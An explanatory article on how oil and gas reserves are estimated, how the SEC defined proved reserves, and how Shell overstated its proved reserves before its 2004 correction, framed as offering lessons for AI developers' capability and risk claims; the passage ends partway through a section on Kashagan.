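# Oil and gas reserves disclosure rules, the 2004 Shell reserves scandal, and what they suggest for AI capability and risk claims

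## What are oil and gas reserves, and why must they be estimated?

On January 9, 2004, the oil company Shell announced that it would remove 3.9 billion barrels of oil equivalent from its "proved reserves", the class of oil and gas in which a company claims the most confidence. Shell's notice, *Proved reserve recategorisation following internal review* (2004), put the cut at a fifth of the total, and later announcements raised it to 4.47 billion barrels. AI developers also publish statements that outsiders can hardly check, about what their models can do and how much harm they might cause. People who want those statements to be reliable can learn from how US regulators have defined and supervised oil companies' reserves since 1978.

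A barrel of oil equivalent is a unit for adding oil and gas together by energy content. Shell counted 5,800 cubic feet of gas as one barrel.

### Oil in place, recoverable resources and reserves

Petroleum is found with water in the small pores of rocks such as sandstone, often a mile or more down. The oil in place is all the oil that a deposit contains. Much of it never comes out, because it clings to the rock or the pressure that drives it toward the wells runs down. Recoverable resources are the part that wells could bring to the surface.

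Reserves are a smaller quantity still. Engineers in most countries use the definition in the Society of Petroleum Engineers' *Petroleum Resources Management System* (2018), which six other professional bodies also sponsor. The society's web page, *Petroleum Reserves and Resources Definitions*, still lists the 2018 revision, now in version 1.03, as current. Oil counts as reserves if it is in a discovered deposit, a defined project can recover it, the project is commercial, and the oil is still in the ground on the date of the estimate. If the deposit has been discovered but the project has no market yet or depends on unfinished technology, the quantities are "contingent resources". Oil that geologists only suspect is a "prospective resource".

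An estimate of reserves therefore involves uncertainty about both whether the company will carry out the project and how much oil the project will yield if it does. Shell's 2004 announcement had much to do with whether and when projects would go ahead. Shell told investors that its estimates of the oil in place, and of what it would ultimately recover, had not materially changed. It also said it expected to return most of the barrels to the proved class as the fields matured.

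Reserves can also shrink without any change in the geology. A lower price makes some wells unprofitable to drill and makes others unprofitable to run sooner. Proved oil reserves in the United States fell 1% in 2024, to about 46 billion barrels, and gas reserves fell 3%. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) attributed the decline to low prices.

### The volumetric method

A new field has no production history, so engineers begin with its size. They work out how much pore space the rock contains, how much of that space holds oil, and what share of the oil will come out:

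oil in place = 7,758 × area × thickness × porosity × (1 − water saturation) ÷ formation volume factor

recoverable oil = oil in place × recovery factor

The area is in acres and the thickness in feet, so the constant converts acre-feet to barrels. *Reserve Estimation Methods* (2025), a University of Mosul tutorial, gives the calculation. An acre-foot, which is one acre covered one foot deep, holds 43,560 cubic feet and a barrel holds 5.615, so an acre-foot holds 7,758 barrels. Porosity is the fraction of the rock that consists of pores, and water saturation is the fraction of the pores that water occupies. The formation volume factor accounts for the oil shrinking as it comes to the surface, where the gas dissolved in it bubbles out.

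For example, a reservoir that covers 2,000 acres with an average thickness of 50 feet contains 100,000 acre-feet of rock, or 776 million barrels by volume. With a porosity of 20%, the pores make up 155 million barrels of that volume. If water fills 30% of the pore space, oil fills the remaining 109 million barrels. Dividing by a formation volume factor of 1.2 gives about 90.5 million barrels of oil at the surface.

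The estimate then depends mostly on the recovery factor. At 15% the field yields 13.6 million barrels, at 25% it yields 22.6 million, and at 35% it yields 31.7 million. All three are plausible before production starts. The factor depends on the rock, the fluids, the spacing of the wells and, above all, what pushes the oil out. Where gas coming out of solution pushes it out, IHS's software manual *Drive Configurations* gives typical recoveries of 10 to 25%. Recoveries from other reservoirs are a good deal higher.

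Small changes in the other inputs also change the estimate substantially. The same reservoir holds 76 million barrels if its porosity is 18% and its water saturation is 35%, but 107 million if they are 22% and 25%. An engineer would struggle to rule out either pair early on. A borehole a foot across passes through less than one square foot of a reservoir that covers 87 million square feet, and engineers have to infer everything between the wells from seismic surveys, geology and experience.

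The thickness used in the estimate should include only the rock that will contribute oil, known as "net pay." Harrell and Cronquist, in *Estimation of Primary Reserves of Crude Oil, Natural Gas, and Condensate*, a chapter of the standard petroleum engineering handbook, rank determining net pay among the most important and most subjective steps in the mapping. The result varies with the purpose of the work. An analyst deciding whether to spend money on completing a well will probably count cautiously, while one estimating the total oil and gas in the reservoir will include more of the same rock, and both can be competent and honest. Harrell and Cronquist add that no calculation of reserves is accurate to more than two significant figures, so 22.6 million barrels is better read as 23 million.

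### Decline curves and analogous fields

Once a field has produced for some time, its production record becomes the better guide to its reserves. A well's output usually falls as the pressure drops. An engineer can plot the decline, extend the curve to the point where the well no longer covers its costs, and add up the output to that point. Suppose a well yields 100,000 barrels in its first year and 10% less each year after that, and the owner will shut it before annual output drops below 20,000. It will produce about 815,000 barrels over its life. If the decline is 12% a year, the total is about 675,000, a sixth less, and an engineer with only a year or two of noisy data may not be able to tell the two rates apart. The Society of Petroleum Engineers warns that decline analysis needs a period of stable operation to be reliable, and that it is especially hard in rock of very low permeability,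 such as shale, where the flow takes a long time to settle.

Before a new field has a production record, engineers often look for an older field with similar rock, fluids, depth, pressure and development plan, and apply its recovery factor or typical yield per well to the new one. Harrell and Cronquist point out that nobody can tell whether the two fields really are alike until the new one has produced long enough for a performance-based estimate, by which time the engineer no longer needs the analogy.

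The methods disagree somewhat even when the data are good. An evaluator writing for the American Association of Petroleum Geologists (AAPG) compared them on a field where 18 boreholes had cut the reservoir and the water level was in little doubt. The decline curve gave an ultimate recovery of 25.5 million barrels, which implied 73 to 85 million barrels in place at the field's usual recovery of 30 to 35%. A calculation from the change in reservoir pressure as oil came out gave 88 million barrels in place, and a computer model of the geology gave 79 million. The evaluator put the gap between the lowest and highest results at 14%. Companies first report reserves in the early years of a field's development, when most fields have much less data.

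### Single figures and ranges

A deterministic estimate, such as the 22.6 million barrels above, is a single best figure calculated from one value for each input. For a probabilistic estimate, the engineer chooses a range for each input. A computer draws a value from every range, calculates the recovery, and repeats this thousands of times. If 9,000 runs out of 10,000 give 13.6 million barrels or more, there is a 90% chance, on those inputs, that the field will produce at least that much. Engineers call this amount P90. P50 and P10 are the amounts that recovery has a 50% and a 10% chance of reaching.

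These percentages are less objective than they look, because people choose the ranges that the computer uses to calculate them. If a team is too sure of its porosity estimate and sets too narrow a range, the actual volume will fall below its P90 figure more than one time in ten.

The Petroleum Resources Management System ties the three reserves classes to these levels. Suppose that the three recovery figures for the example field happen to be its P90, P50 and P10:

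| Cumulative estimate | Chance that recovery will equal or exceed it | Example field, million barrels | Class added at this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proved (1P) | at least 90% | 13.6 | proved, 13.6 |
| Proved plus probable (2P) | at least 50% | 22.6 | probable, about 9 |
| Proved plus probable plus possible (3P) | at least 10% | 31.7 | possible, about 9 |

The percentages apply to the running totals in the first column, not to the separate classes. The EIA's *Public company proved oil and natural gas reserves were mostly unchanged* (2024) comes close to applying them to the classes when it describes probable reserves as having a 50% probability of extraction. In the example, the field has a 50% chance of yielding at least 22.6 million barrels in all. The first of the 9 million probable barrels, just above the proved 13.6 million, have almost a 90% chance of being recovered, and the chance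 falls to 50% only for the last of them.

Engineers who work deterministically assign the classes by judgment, often according to distance from what a well has shown. In an example from Harrell and Cronquist, one well finds oil down to 10,550 feet below sea level, where its readings stop, and another finds water at 10,650 feet. The boundary between oil and water lies somewhere between those depths, so only the oil above 10,550 feet can count as proved. An engineer might count the oil from there down to the midpoint, 10,600 feet, as probable, and any oil between the midpoint and the water as possible. Harrell and Cronquist admit that the choice of the midpoint is arbitrary.

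The Society of Petroleum Engineers requires "reasonable certainty" for proved reserves, as does the legal definition used by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In a probabilistic estimate, the society takes this to mean at least a 90% chance that the quantity recovered will equal or exceed the estimate. In a deterministic estimate, it means a "high degree of confidence", with no number attached. Harrell and Cronquist doubt that the two standards are equivalent. Engineers who work deterministically mostly use average porosity, average water saturation and an expected recovery factor, which produce a middling estimate. Using a cautious recovery factor, or counting only oil above the lowest depth at which a well has found it, moves the result somewhere between P50 and P90. They judge that deterministic figures for proved reserves seldom, if ever, meet the 90% test, and that most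 are closer to 50%. If they are right, two companies could both report "proved" reserves in good faith and mean quite different levels of certainty.

The difference grows when a company adds its fields together. Suppose it has ten fields like the one in the example, each with a P90 of 13.6 million barrels and a central estimate of 22.6 million. The proved figures add up to 136 million. If the errors in the ten estimates are independent and roughly bell-shaped, high and low results will partly cancel, and the ten fields together have a 90% chance of producing at least about 198 million barrels. The chance that they produce less than 136 million is below one in ten thousand. A large company's total, calculated this way, should therefore be far safer than the figure for any single field. The total has no such safety margin if the field figures are really closer to P50, and little if the errors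 have a common cause, such as a fall in the oil price or a head-office instruction that every field follows.

### Why investors watch reserves

An oil company sells some of its main asset every day, and its balance sheet does not show how many barrels are left. Investors therefore use reserves figures to judge how long the business can continue and what it might be worth. Shell's shares fell by $4.15 in New York on the day it announced that it was lowering its proved reserves estimate, and the rating agencies Standard & Poor's and Moody's put its top credit rating under review, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Royal Dutch/Shell lowers proved reserves estimate 20%* (2004). Shell had reported enough proved reserves for 13.3 years of production, but a Standard & Poor's analyst now put the figure at just above ten years.

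Outsiders have few ways to test such figures. Ron Harrell, who co-wrote the handbook chapter and was then chairman of the consulting firm Ryder Scott, told Oil & Gas Journal that partners in the same field often estimate its reserves differently. He called the data "highly interpretative" and said "that is why we use the term 'estimate.'"

Analysts watch the reserves replacement ratio more closely than any other measure. It is the net amount of proved reserves a company adds in a period, divided by its production in that period. Additions include discoveries, purchases less sales, and revisions to earlier estimates. A ratio below 100% means the company has not replaced all the oil and gas it produced. The SEC's *Order Instituting Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2004), which settled the regulator's case against Shell, describes the ratio as a key performance indicator in the industry.

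Suppose a company produces 100 million barrels in a year. It discovers 50 million, buys 20 million, and raises its estimates for old fields by 10 million, so its reserve replacement ratio is 80%. If its engineers then reclassify another 30 million barrels from probable to proved, the ratio rises to 110%, although nobody has found any new oil. The reclassification may be sound, since drilling and production do turn probable reserves into proved ones, but a reader cannot tell from the ratio alone.

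For that reason, the make-up of the ratio matters as much as its level. The EIA added up the reports of 175 listed companies for 2023, which produced 21.2 billion barrels of oil equivalent that year. They gained 14.9 billion from discoveries, extensions of known fields and improved recovery, 7.6 billion from purchases and 3.4 billion from upward revisions, and they sold 2.5 billion. Their ratio was about 110%, but discoveries, extensions and improved recovery alone replaced only about 70% of production. In the week of Shell's announcement, analysts at Banc of America Securities found that upward revisions had supplied 37% of the major oil companies' reserves replacement over the previous ten years, against 1% for the smaller independents. The analysts told clients they had long thought that many of the majors booked proved reserves more aggressively.

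## What did the SEC require before reserves could be called "proved"?

The SEC defined proved reserves because Congress wanted better energy statistics. In December 1975, two years after the Arab oil embargo, Congress passed the Energy Policy and Conservation Act. Section 503, now in the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare*, required the SEC to ensure that oil and gas producers followed proper accounting practices, so the government could build "a reliable energy data base". Congress wanted costs for each stage from prospecting to production, and reserves figures to compare with them. It gave the SEC 24 months and allowed it to rely on the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), the private body that sets US accounting standards.

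### The attempt to put reserves in the accounts

Producers at the time could account for dry holes, wells that find nothing worth producing, in two ways. Under "successful efforts" accounting, a company charges the cost of a dry hole against profit at once. Under "full cost" accounting, it treats that cost as part of the price of finding oil elsewhere and spreads it over later years. If a company drills four wells at $5 million each and one finds oil, it records a $15 million expense and a $5 million asset under successful efforts, or a $20 million asset and no immediate expense under full cost.

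About half the industry used full cost accounting and half used successful efforts, according to the SEC Historical Society's *Oil and Gas*. In December 1977 the FASB required every company to use successful efforts. Small producers, who relied on full cost, objected that the change would make their earnings lower and more volatile and make it harder to raise money. They won support from Congress and two federal agencies, and in August 1978 the SEC overruled the FASB and allowed both methods.

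At the same time, the SEC proposed a third method, reserve recognition accounting. Schreider (1980), in *Oil & Gas accounting*, a guide for clients of the accounting firm Touche Ross, reports the SEC's view that the two traditional methods did not tell investors enough. Both record what a company has spent, so a company that spends $10 million and finds a field worth $500 million shows an asset of about $10 million. Under the new method, the company would put the value of its proved reserves on the balance sheet and count changes in that value as income.

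The SEC first had companies try the method in supplementary tables, for fiscal years ending after December 25, 1979. Its sample table shows how much of a company's result could come from something other than finding oil. The sample company gained $1,110,000 from new reserves. Price changes added $683,000 to the value of old reserves, and other revisions subtracted $239,000. The passage of time added $749,000, because future income is worth more when it is a year nearer. After costs of $1,450,000, the pre-tax result was $853,000, or $170,000 without the price changes.

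The audit committee of Standard Oil of California told the SEC's chairman in 1979 that this was "a radical, untested and impractical idea". Schreider thought the main difficulty for companies and their auditors was the uncertainty of the reserves estimates. The SEC evidently saw the risk too, since it protected companies from liability for the new figures unless they had prepared them without a reasonable basis or disclosed them in bad faith.

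The SEC gave up the idea of moving these values into the main accounts. In November 1982 the FASB issued Statement of Financial Accounting Standards No. 69, which the SEC accepted. Companies would report their proved quantities, and a value for them, as supplementary information alongside the accounts. Statement 69 calls this value the standardized measure:

standardized measure = (year-end prices × proved quantities) − future production and development costs − future income taxes, all discounted at 10% a year

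Suppose a company has 3 million proved barrels and will produce 1 million a year. At a year-end price of $30 a barrel, it will take in $30 million a year and keep $15 million after $10 million in costs and $5 million in taxes, or $45 million over three years. Discounting each year's $15 million at 10% gives a standardized measure of $37.3 million. The fixed rate makes companies easier to compare, but the resulting figure is a poor guide to what a buyer would pay, because a company must apply the same 10% to a field in Texas and to a field in a country at war.

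Proved reserves still affected reported profit. A company using the full cost method spreads its past spending over its proved barrels and charges a share against profit as it produces them. If it has $100 million of costs and 10 million proved barrels, it charges $10 million when it produces 1 million barrels. If it raises its estimate to 12.5 million barrels, the charge falls to $8 million and its pre-tax profit rises by $2 million.

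### The definition, phrase by phrase

Under the SEC's old rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations section *Financial accounting and reporting for oil and gas producing activities*, proved reserves were the quantities that geological and engineering data showed "with reasonable certainty" to be recoverable from "known reservoirs" under "existing economic and operating conditions". The SEC adopted the rule in August 1978, revised the definition that December and renumbered the rule as Rule 4-10 in 1980, according to its *Modernization of the Oil and Gas Reporting Requirements* (2008).

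The SEC's rule did not define "reasonable certainty." The SEC's engineering staff came closest to explaining it in *Excerpt from Current Issues and Rulemaking Projects Outline* (November 2000). They wrote that as more data arrive, an upward revision should be "much more likely" than a downward one. A median estimate fails this test because the field is as likely to yield less than the estimate as more. The staff knew that many companies using deterministic methods reported a median or best estimate anyway, and called this an inconsistency that needed resolving. Yet they thought it premature to adopt the Society of Petroleum Engineers' 90% level or any other number, so companies knew that their estimates should be conservative but not how conservative.

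The SEC required actual production or a "conclusive formation test", which shows that the rock will yield oil or gas in worthwhile amounts, before a company could treat a reservoir as "known". The staff interpreted this strictly. A sample of 100 cubic centimeters drawn up on a cable was not necessarily conclusive, and a flow of a few hundred barrels a day was not necessarily conclusive in a remote location. Instrument readings from the borehole could replace a test only if they and the rock samples overwhelmingly indicated that the reservoir would produce, and if the rock resembled a producing reservoir in the same field, which the staff expected to be rare. Companies also had to exclude undrilled prospects and oil from shale or coal. They could count the extra oil from injecting water or gas into a reservoir only after a pilot project or a working installation had supported the engineers'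 analysis.

The rule also limited how deep a company could count reserves. If no well had reached the water beneath the oil, the company could count only down to the "lowest known hydrocarbons". It could raise the estimate once production showed there was more below. This limit made upward revisions more likely, because companies often had good reason to expect the oil they were leaving out.

"Existing economic and operating conditions" meant the prices and costs on the date of the estimate. A company could assume a later price change only if a contract provided for it. Statement 69 required year-end prices, and the SEC staff took this to mean the price on the last day of the fiscal year. They rejected monthly averages, even for producers whose buyers paid monthly average prices.

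According to Ryder Scott (2014), the definitions date from a time of relatively stable prices and long-term gas contracts, when one day's price was a fair guide to the next year's. It is a much worse guide when prices swing. Suppose the well in the earlier decline-curve example, whose output falls 10% a year from 100,000 barrels, costs $400,000 a year to run. At $20 a barrel, it covers that cost until output falls below 20,000 barrels a year, so its reserves are the same 815,000 barrels as before. If the price on December 31 is $10, it covers the cost only until output falls below 40,000 barrels a year, and its reserves are about 613,000 barrels. The company would have to report a quarter less oil even if the price recovered in January.

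### Undrilled land and unproved reserves

Proved reserves are "developed" if existing wells and equipment can recover them, and "undeveloped" if they need new wells or major spending. On undrilled land, the SEC mostly let companies claim proved reserves only in drilling units (the areas assigned to single wells) next to a productive one. On a square grid, each unit has eight neighbors, counting diagonals, so under that limit a company with one productive well could claim at most nine units, including the well's own.

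To count anything farther away, the company had to demonstrate "with certainty" that production would continue from the existing formation. The SEC staff pointed out that the rule did not qualify "certainty" with a word such as "reasonable". They would not accept a seismic survey on its own, because it can show the shape of the rock but not whether oil or gas will flow through it. If pressure or production tests showed that two wells were connected, the company could count the oil and gas between them. The SEC later relaxed the test to "reasonable certainty", as its compliance guide *Oil and Gas Reporting Modernization* explains.

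Companies also could not report their less certain barrels separately. Item 102 of Regulation S-K, which the SEC adopted in 1982, barred them from including any estimate except proved reserves in their filings, unless state or foreign law required it. The ban kept speculative figures out of annual reports, but it also hid the range of the estimate. An investor who read that a field had 13.6 million proved barrels could not learn from the filing whether the company's central estimate was 15 million or 50 million.

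The ban did not cover press releases and websites, where SEC staff found companies using the terms "probable", "possible" and "recoverable" reserves. The staff asked those companies to add a warning that the SEC did not allow such terms in filings. A company could therefore publish one figure for a field in its filings and a much larger one in a press release.

### What the staff added in 2000 and 2001

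The SEC's staff published their interpretation of the rule in June 2000, November 2000 and March 2001. They said new seismic methods and computer models had led to inconsistent reporting. In a 2003 letter to Shell, Roger Schwall, an assistant director at the SEC, gave the further reason that the engineering societies had not written their definitions "for the sole objective of protection of U.S. investors". Goldstein (2008), a lawyer for Shell's former chairman, quotes the letter but disputes that the guidance had any legal force. The March 2001 document, the SEC's *Frequently Requested Accounting and Financial Reporting Interpretations and Guidance* (2001), itself carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily reflect the Commission's views.

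Much of the guidance dealt with geology, but the most demanding parts for large new projects were commercial. In undeveloped regions, a company had to show with reasonable certainty that a market existed for the oil or gas. An economic way to extract, treat and transport the product also had to exist already or be likely to exist soon. The transport requirement was harder to meet for gas, because gas needs a pipeline or a liquefaction plant, while oil can travel in an ordinary tanker.

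The company also had to be committed to building whatever the project needed. The staff's examples of evidence included signed sales contracts, approved budgets, firm timetables, environmental permits and the start of construction. They did not require any one of these, but they did require reasonable certainty that the company would obtain financing. A very long delay could by itself create enough doubt to disqualify the reserves.

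Finally, oil companies often hold a field under a government license that expires before the field is depleted. If the government could end the license, the company could not assume a renewal unless "a long and clear track record" showed that renewals were a matter of course.

### A gas field that fails

A hypothetical company has a gas field off a remote coast at the end of 2001. Its central estimate of recoverable gas is 1,500 billion cubic feet, or about 260 million barrels of oil equivalent, spread evenly over 15 drilling units. It has drilled one well, which flowed strongly in a test. The company hopes to start production in 2006 at 50 billion cubic feet a year, and its license expires at the end of 2015. It has no customer for the gas, and its board has not yet approved a pipeline or a liquefaction plant.

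| Test | What the company can show | Gas that could still count, billion cubic feet |
|---|---|---|
| Known reservoir | A conclusive flow test | 1,500 |
| Lateral extent | One productive unit and good data on its eight neighbors; only seismic data for the other six | 900 |
| Depth | Gas down to the bottom of the well, with a third of the estimated gas lying deeper | 600 |
| License | Ten years of production before expiry, and no history of renewals | 500 |
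| Market and commitment | No buyer, no approved project and no financing | 0 |

The limits on extent, depth and license each reduce the quantity that could count as proved, but the company cannot book any of the field because it fails the market and commitment requirements. A better geological model would not change that, and SEC staff also regarded computer simulations as speculative for a new reservoir with few wells and little production history.

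The company could book 500 billion cubic feet without drilling another well if it signed a long-term sales contract the following year, approved the project and arranged the financing, and if the project made money at the contract price. A reliable history of license renewals would let it book another 100 billion. It would need new wells or production results to book the remaining 900 billion.

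## How did Shell overstate its proved reserves by almost a quarter?

Shell overstated its proved reserves mainly by counting oil and gas before it had a buyer, an approved project or a credible production schedule. In August 2004, the SEC concluded that the overstatement happened because Shell wanted its reserves replacement ratio to look strong, its internal guidelines did not follow Rule 4-10, and its internal controls were weak. The SEC also found that Shell either knew the reserves did not qualify or was reckless in not knowing. Shell paid a $120 million penalty and settled without admitting or denying the findings, which were therefore not tested in court.

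A second account supports most of the facts. Shell's audit committee hired the law firm Davis Polk & Wardwell to investigate, and the firm's summary appears in Royal Dutch/Shell's *The report to the Group Audit Committee and the reserves recategorisation review* (2004). The lawyers interviewed more than 90 people in under two months, none of them under oath, but relied heavily on internal documents. The boards of Shell's then two parent companies, Royal Dutch and Shell Transport, accepted the report in full.

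### The 1998 guideline

By 1997, Shell had reported lower replacement ratios than its competitors for several years. Its exploration and production division set up a "Value Creation Team" to find out, among other things, whether Shell was more cautious than its competitors in classifying reserves as proved. The team reported in 1998 that Shell was more conservative about developed reserves but "early in registering" undeveloped ones.

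Shell had traditionally used probabilistic estimates, while its American competitors used deterministic ones. The team considered switching every field to the deterministic method, which would have made Shell's figures directly comparable with theirs. It expected the switch to raise Shell's developed reserves and lower its undeveloped reserves, so the total "may not benefit significantly". According to the SEC, Shell decided against the switch partly for that reason.

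Shell changed its method only for mature fields. It told its operating units to raise these fields' proved reserves to the "expectation" estimate, its term for the central estimate of what a field would still produce. A field generally counted as mature once its total production exceeded 30% of its expectation reserves. Shell kept the old method for immature fields, where the team had thought a full switch would reduce the figures.

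Suppose a mature field produces 1 million barrels a year, and its engineers have a cautious estimate of 10 million barrels remaining and a central estimate of 14 million. Under the new guideline, the company adds the 4 million barrel difference to its proved reserves without drilling anything. This one-time addition replaces four years of the field's production, but the proved figure no longer has the margin of safety that the SEC staff expected.

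There was a case for the change. A long production record narrows the uncertainty, and if Harrell and Cronquist are right that most deterministic estimates of proved reserves are close to P50, Shell's competitors were doing much the same. But Shell adopted their method only for the fields where it would raise the total, which is harder to defend.

The new guideline accounted for nearly 40% of the proved reserves that Shell added in 1998, and for more than 1.2 billion barrels of oil equivalent (boe) by the end of 2001. Some operating units, particularly in Nigeria, raised their figures without the detailed analysis needed to support them. Shell told investors about the change in one sentence of its 1998 annual report: "Estimation methods have been refined during 1998." Shell reported a replacement ratio of 182% for that year.

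Undeveloped reserves made up 88% of the quantity that Shell eventually removed, according to Royal Dutch/Shell's *Form 20-F/A (Amendment No. 1)*, its corrected 2002 annual report, filed in July 2004. Until September 2003, Shell's guidelines for new producing regions required neither an existing market nor a commitment to build the project. They also urged staff to "exert caution" when removing reserves, so as to "minimize fluctuations" from year to year. The guidelines therefore made it easy to book a doubtful project and discouraged staff from removing it later.

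### Gorgon

In 1997, Shell booked more than 550 million boe of proved reserves at Gorgon, a large gas field discovered off the northwest coast of Australia in 1980. A prospective buyer had shown interest, but Shell had no sales contract, no firm development plan and no final investment decision, the formal approval to spend money on a project. Shell's guidelines required only an "expectation of availability of markets". Davis Polk thought Gorgon had arguably met this loose test for a brief period but had never met the SEC's. The lawyers found no written record of who had decided to book the gas, or why.

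By 1999, the Asian economic crisis had at least delayed any demand there was for the gas. That year, further technical work by the field's operator indicated about 20% more gas than before, according to Davis Polk. Shell declined to book the extra gas because it had no market, but kept the original 550 million boe booked even though it had no market either.

None of Shell's partners in Gorgon had booked proved reserves there. They owned shares of the same field and faced the same lack of customers, which is good evidence that the problem was Shell's standard for booking reserves, not the field's geology. In March 2000, regional managers told Shell's Australian affiliate to look at ways of removing Gorgon gradually, for example by offsetting it against new reserves that Shell hoped to book at Sunrise, a gas field in the Timor Sea. Shell did not book those reserves, and Gorgon stayed in the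 proved total until 2004.

### Nigeria

Shell's onshore and shallow-water business in Nigeria had booked very large oil reserves during the 1990s, and the 1998 guideline increased them further. But it would be difficult to produce all that oil before the license expired. Suppose a license has ten years left and a company produces 60 million barrels a year. At that rate it can count 600 million barrels. If it has already booked 1,000 million, it must forecast average output of 100 million a year.

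An engineer should forecast production first and derive the reserves from the forecast. In January 2000, managers of the exploration and production division were warned in a presentation that the Nigerian forecasts seemed to have been "reverse engineered" to support the reserves. Perhaps more than 600 million boe of reserves depended on those forecasts. They assumed a more stable economy and bigger production quotas, both for Shell from the Nigerian authorities and for Nigeria from OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel, although Rule 4-10 required companies to assume existing conditions. Actual production was well below the forecasts throughout the period. The managers stopped new bookings in Nigeria but left the old ones in place.

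The license may have been less of an obstacle than it seemed, because Nigerian and American lawyers advised Shell in late 2002 and early 2003 that it had the equivalent of a legal right to an extension. But Shell had no sufficiently developed plan for producing much of the oil. In September 2003, an internal review found that projects in the business plans did not support about 750 million boe of the reported reserves. By November it had found another 800 million boe in projects that were not far enough advanced. The total of 1.55 billion boe is close to Nigeria's share of the final correction, which was 36%, or about 1.6 billion boe.

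### Oman

Shell owned 34% of Petroleum Development Oman (PDO), and the Omani government owned 60%. At the end of 2000, Shell and PDO applied the 1998 guideline and raised the proved reserves of Oman's mature fields to the expectation estimate, which added 251 million boe to Shell's total. Davis Polk found that Shell's head office had encouraged the increase and that too little technical work supported it.

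Petroleum Development Oman's production began to fall steeply in mid-2001, and within months the company withdrew its long-term business plan. Oman's government, which had paid Shell fees for booking expectation reserves, questioned the volumes. Shell agreed to a $30 million "down payment" on the refund it expected to owe.

Shell kept the reserves anyway. The proved figure now depended on Oman's production holding steady until the license expired in 2012. Over ten years, steady production yields ten times the first year's output. If production falls by 10% a year, the total is only about 6.5 times, or about a third less. Shell eventually removed 393 million boe in Oman. Of this, 144 million belonged to projects that were not far enough advanced, and no identified project supported the other 249 million.

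Of the three cases, Oman comes closest to a mistake about what was underground, because the wells produced less than Shell had expected. But the central estimate was a poor basis for proved reserves even before production fell, and the barrels with no project to produce them would not have qualified as proved however well the field performed.

### How much of the error was geological?

Shell's amended filing sorts the errors by cause:

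| Cause | What was wrong | Main examples |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | Too little commitment to build the project | Nigeria; Ormen Lange, Norway; Pohokura, New Zealand |
| Market | Too little evidence of future demand | Gorgon and other Australian fields |
| Government approval | Approval not sufficiently assured | Kashagan, Kazakhstan; Corrib, Ireland; Tempa Rossa, Italy; Waddenzee, Netherlands |
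| Performance | Production had fallen or projects had slipped | Middle East and Nigeria |
| Price | Shell used its planning prices instead of year-end prices | Production-sharing contracts |
| Technical evidence | Too little data on the reservoir or the recovery method | Oil and gas too far from a well; unproven recovery methods |

Shell's figures allow a rough breakdown of the correction, although it did not publish a volume for each cause. Prices accounted for 7% of the correction, or about 310 million boe. Reserves too far from a well accounted for 180 million boe, and reserves that depended on unproven recovery methods for 160 million. Another 89 million boe were Canadian royalties, which Shell should not have counted. That leaves about 3.7 billion boe, or five-sixths of the total, for investment, markets, approvals and performance.

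Shell charged another 332 million boe of technical errors to 2003 instead of correcting earlier years. Most involved oil or gas below the lowest depth at which a well had found it, or computer models that production had not yet confirmed. Including these errors raises the technical share only to about 14%. Even in these cases, Shell lacked the kind of evidence the SEC accepted, but may have been right about what the rock contained.

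The partners' estimates of proved reserves in Ormen Lange, a Norwegian gas field, varied substantially, according to Norsk Hydro's *Hydro concludes dialogue with SEC regarding proved undeveloped reserves* (2004). After discussions with the SEC, Hydro booked its 18.07% share at 234 million boe, 102 million less than before. That implies proved reserves of about 1.3 billion boe for the whole field, compared with about 1.9 billion under Hydro's earlier booking.

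Errors about markets and commitment are easier to check than disagreements about the reservoir. An outsider needs seismic data and years of training to dispute a recovery factor, but anyone with access to the files could have seen that Gorgon had no sales contract. These errors can also disappear without new knowledge of the reservoir. Shell found that it had booked about 930 million boe too early, mainly in deep water off West Africa and on Australia's North West Shelf, but that these reserves had become valid by the end of 2002 because it had since made the investments or signed the contracts.

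### The corrected figures

Shell corrected its reserves from 1997 onward. The SEC's order gives the replacement ratios from 1998:

| Year | Proved reserves first reported, billion boe | Overstatement, billion boe | Share of reported reserves | Replacement ratio, reported | Replacement ratio, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 19.36 | 3.13 | 16% | – | – |
| 1998 | 20.46 | 3.78 | 18% | 182% | 134% |
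| 1999 | 19.87 | 4.58 | 23% | 56% | −5% |
| 2000 | 19.46 | 4.84 | 25% | 69% | 50% |
| 2001 | 19.10 | 4.53 | 24% | 74% | 97% |
| 2002 | 19.35 | 4.47 | 23% | 117% | 121% |

The corrected ratio is higher than the reported one in 2001 and 2002, although Shell's reserves were still overstated by more than a fifth. This happens because the ratio depends on how much the overstatement changes during the year:

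corrected ratio ≈ reported ratio − (increase in overstatement ÷ production)

In 1999, Shell's reported reserves fell by 587 million boe, while its corrected reserves fell by 1,392 million. The reported and corrected replacement ratios both imply production of about 1.33 billion boe. On the reported figures, Shell added about 740 million boe, or 56% of production. On the corrected figures, sales of reserves and downward revisions exceeded additions by about 60 million boe, which gives the ratio of −5%.

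A reserve replacement ratio compares the reserves a company adds with the oil and gas it produces, so a company that overstates its total reserves by the same amount every year will report an almost accurate ratio. Shell's overstatement shrank in 2001 and 2002 as some early bookings became valid, which raised the corrected ratios for those years. The correction changed Shell's ratio for 2000 to 2002 only from 87% to 90%, but it cut the ratio for 1998 to 2002 from 100% to 80%.

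Part of the fall in 1999 came from the SEC's rule on year-end prices. Under a production-sharing contract, a government lets an oil company recover its costs in barrels, so the company receives fewer barrels when the price rises. A company owed $200 million receives 20 million barrels at $10 each, but only 8 million at $25. Oil prices more than doubled during 1999, but Shell kept using its own planning prices. By the end of the year, using those instead of year-end prices accounted for 12% of the overstatement, or about 550 million boe. A year earlier, it accounted for at most about 380 million, because Nigeria and Australia made up 90% of the total. The price difference therefore accounts for at least 170 million of the 805 million boe increase in the overstatement during 1999, and possibly much more.

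The correction affected Shell's profits much less than its reserves. It reduced net income by $80 million in 2000, $42 million in 2001 and $108 million in 2002, or about 1% of 2002 profit. The effect was small because companies spread the cost of existing wells over developed reserves, and most of the barrels Shell removed were undeveloped. The standardized measure for 2002 fell by only 9%, or $6.6 billion, compared with 23% for reserves, because the removed barrels were expensive to develop and many were in areas with low profit margins. The overstatement helped Shell most by raising its replacement ratio.

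### Kashagan and the 2002 ratio

In September 2002, Shell booked 380 million boe in Kashagan, an offshore field in Kazakhstan, although it did not expect a final investment decision until 2003 at the earliest. The SEC calculated that this one booking raised Shell's replacement ratio for the year by about 26 percentage points. The production figure behind that calculation is:

380 million boe ÷ 0.26 ≈ 1.46 billion boe

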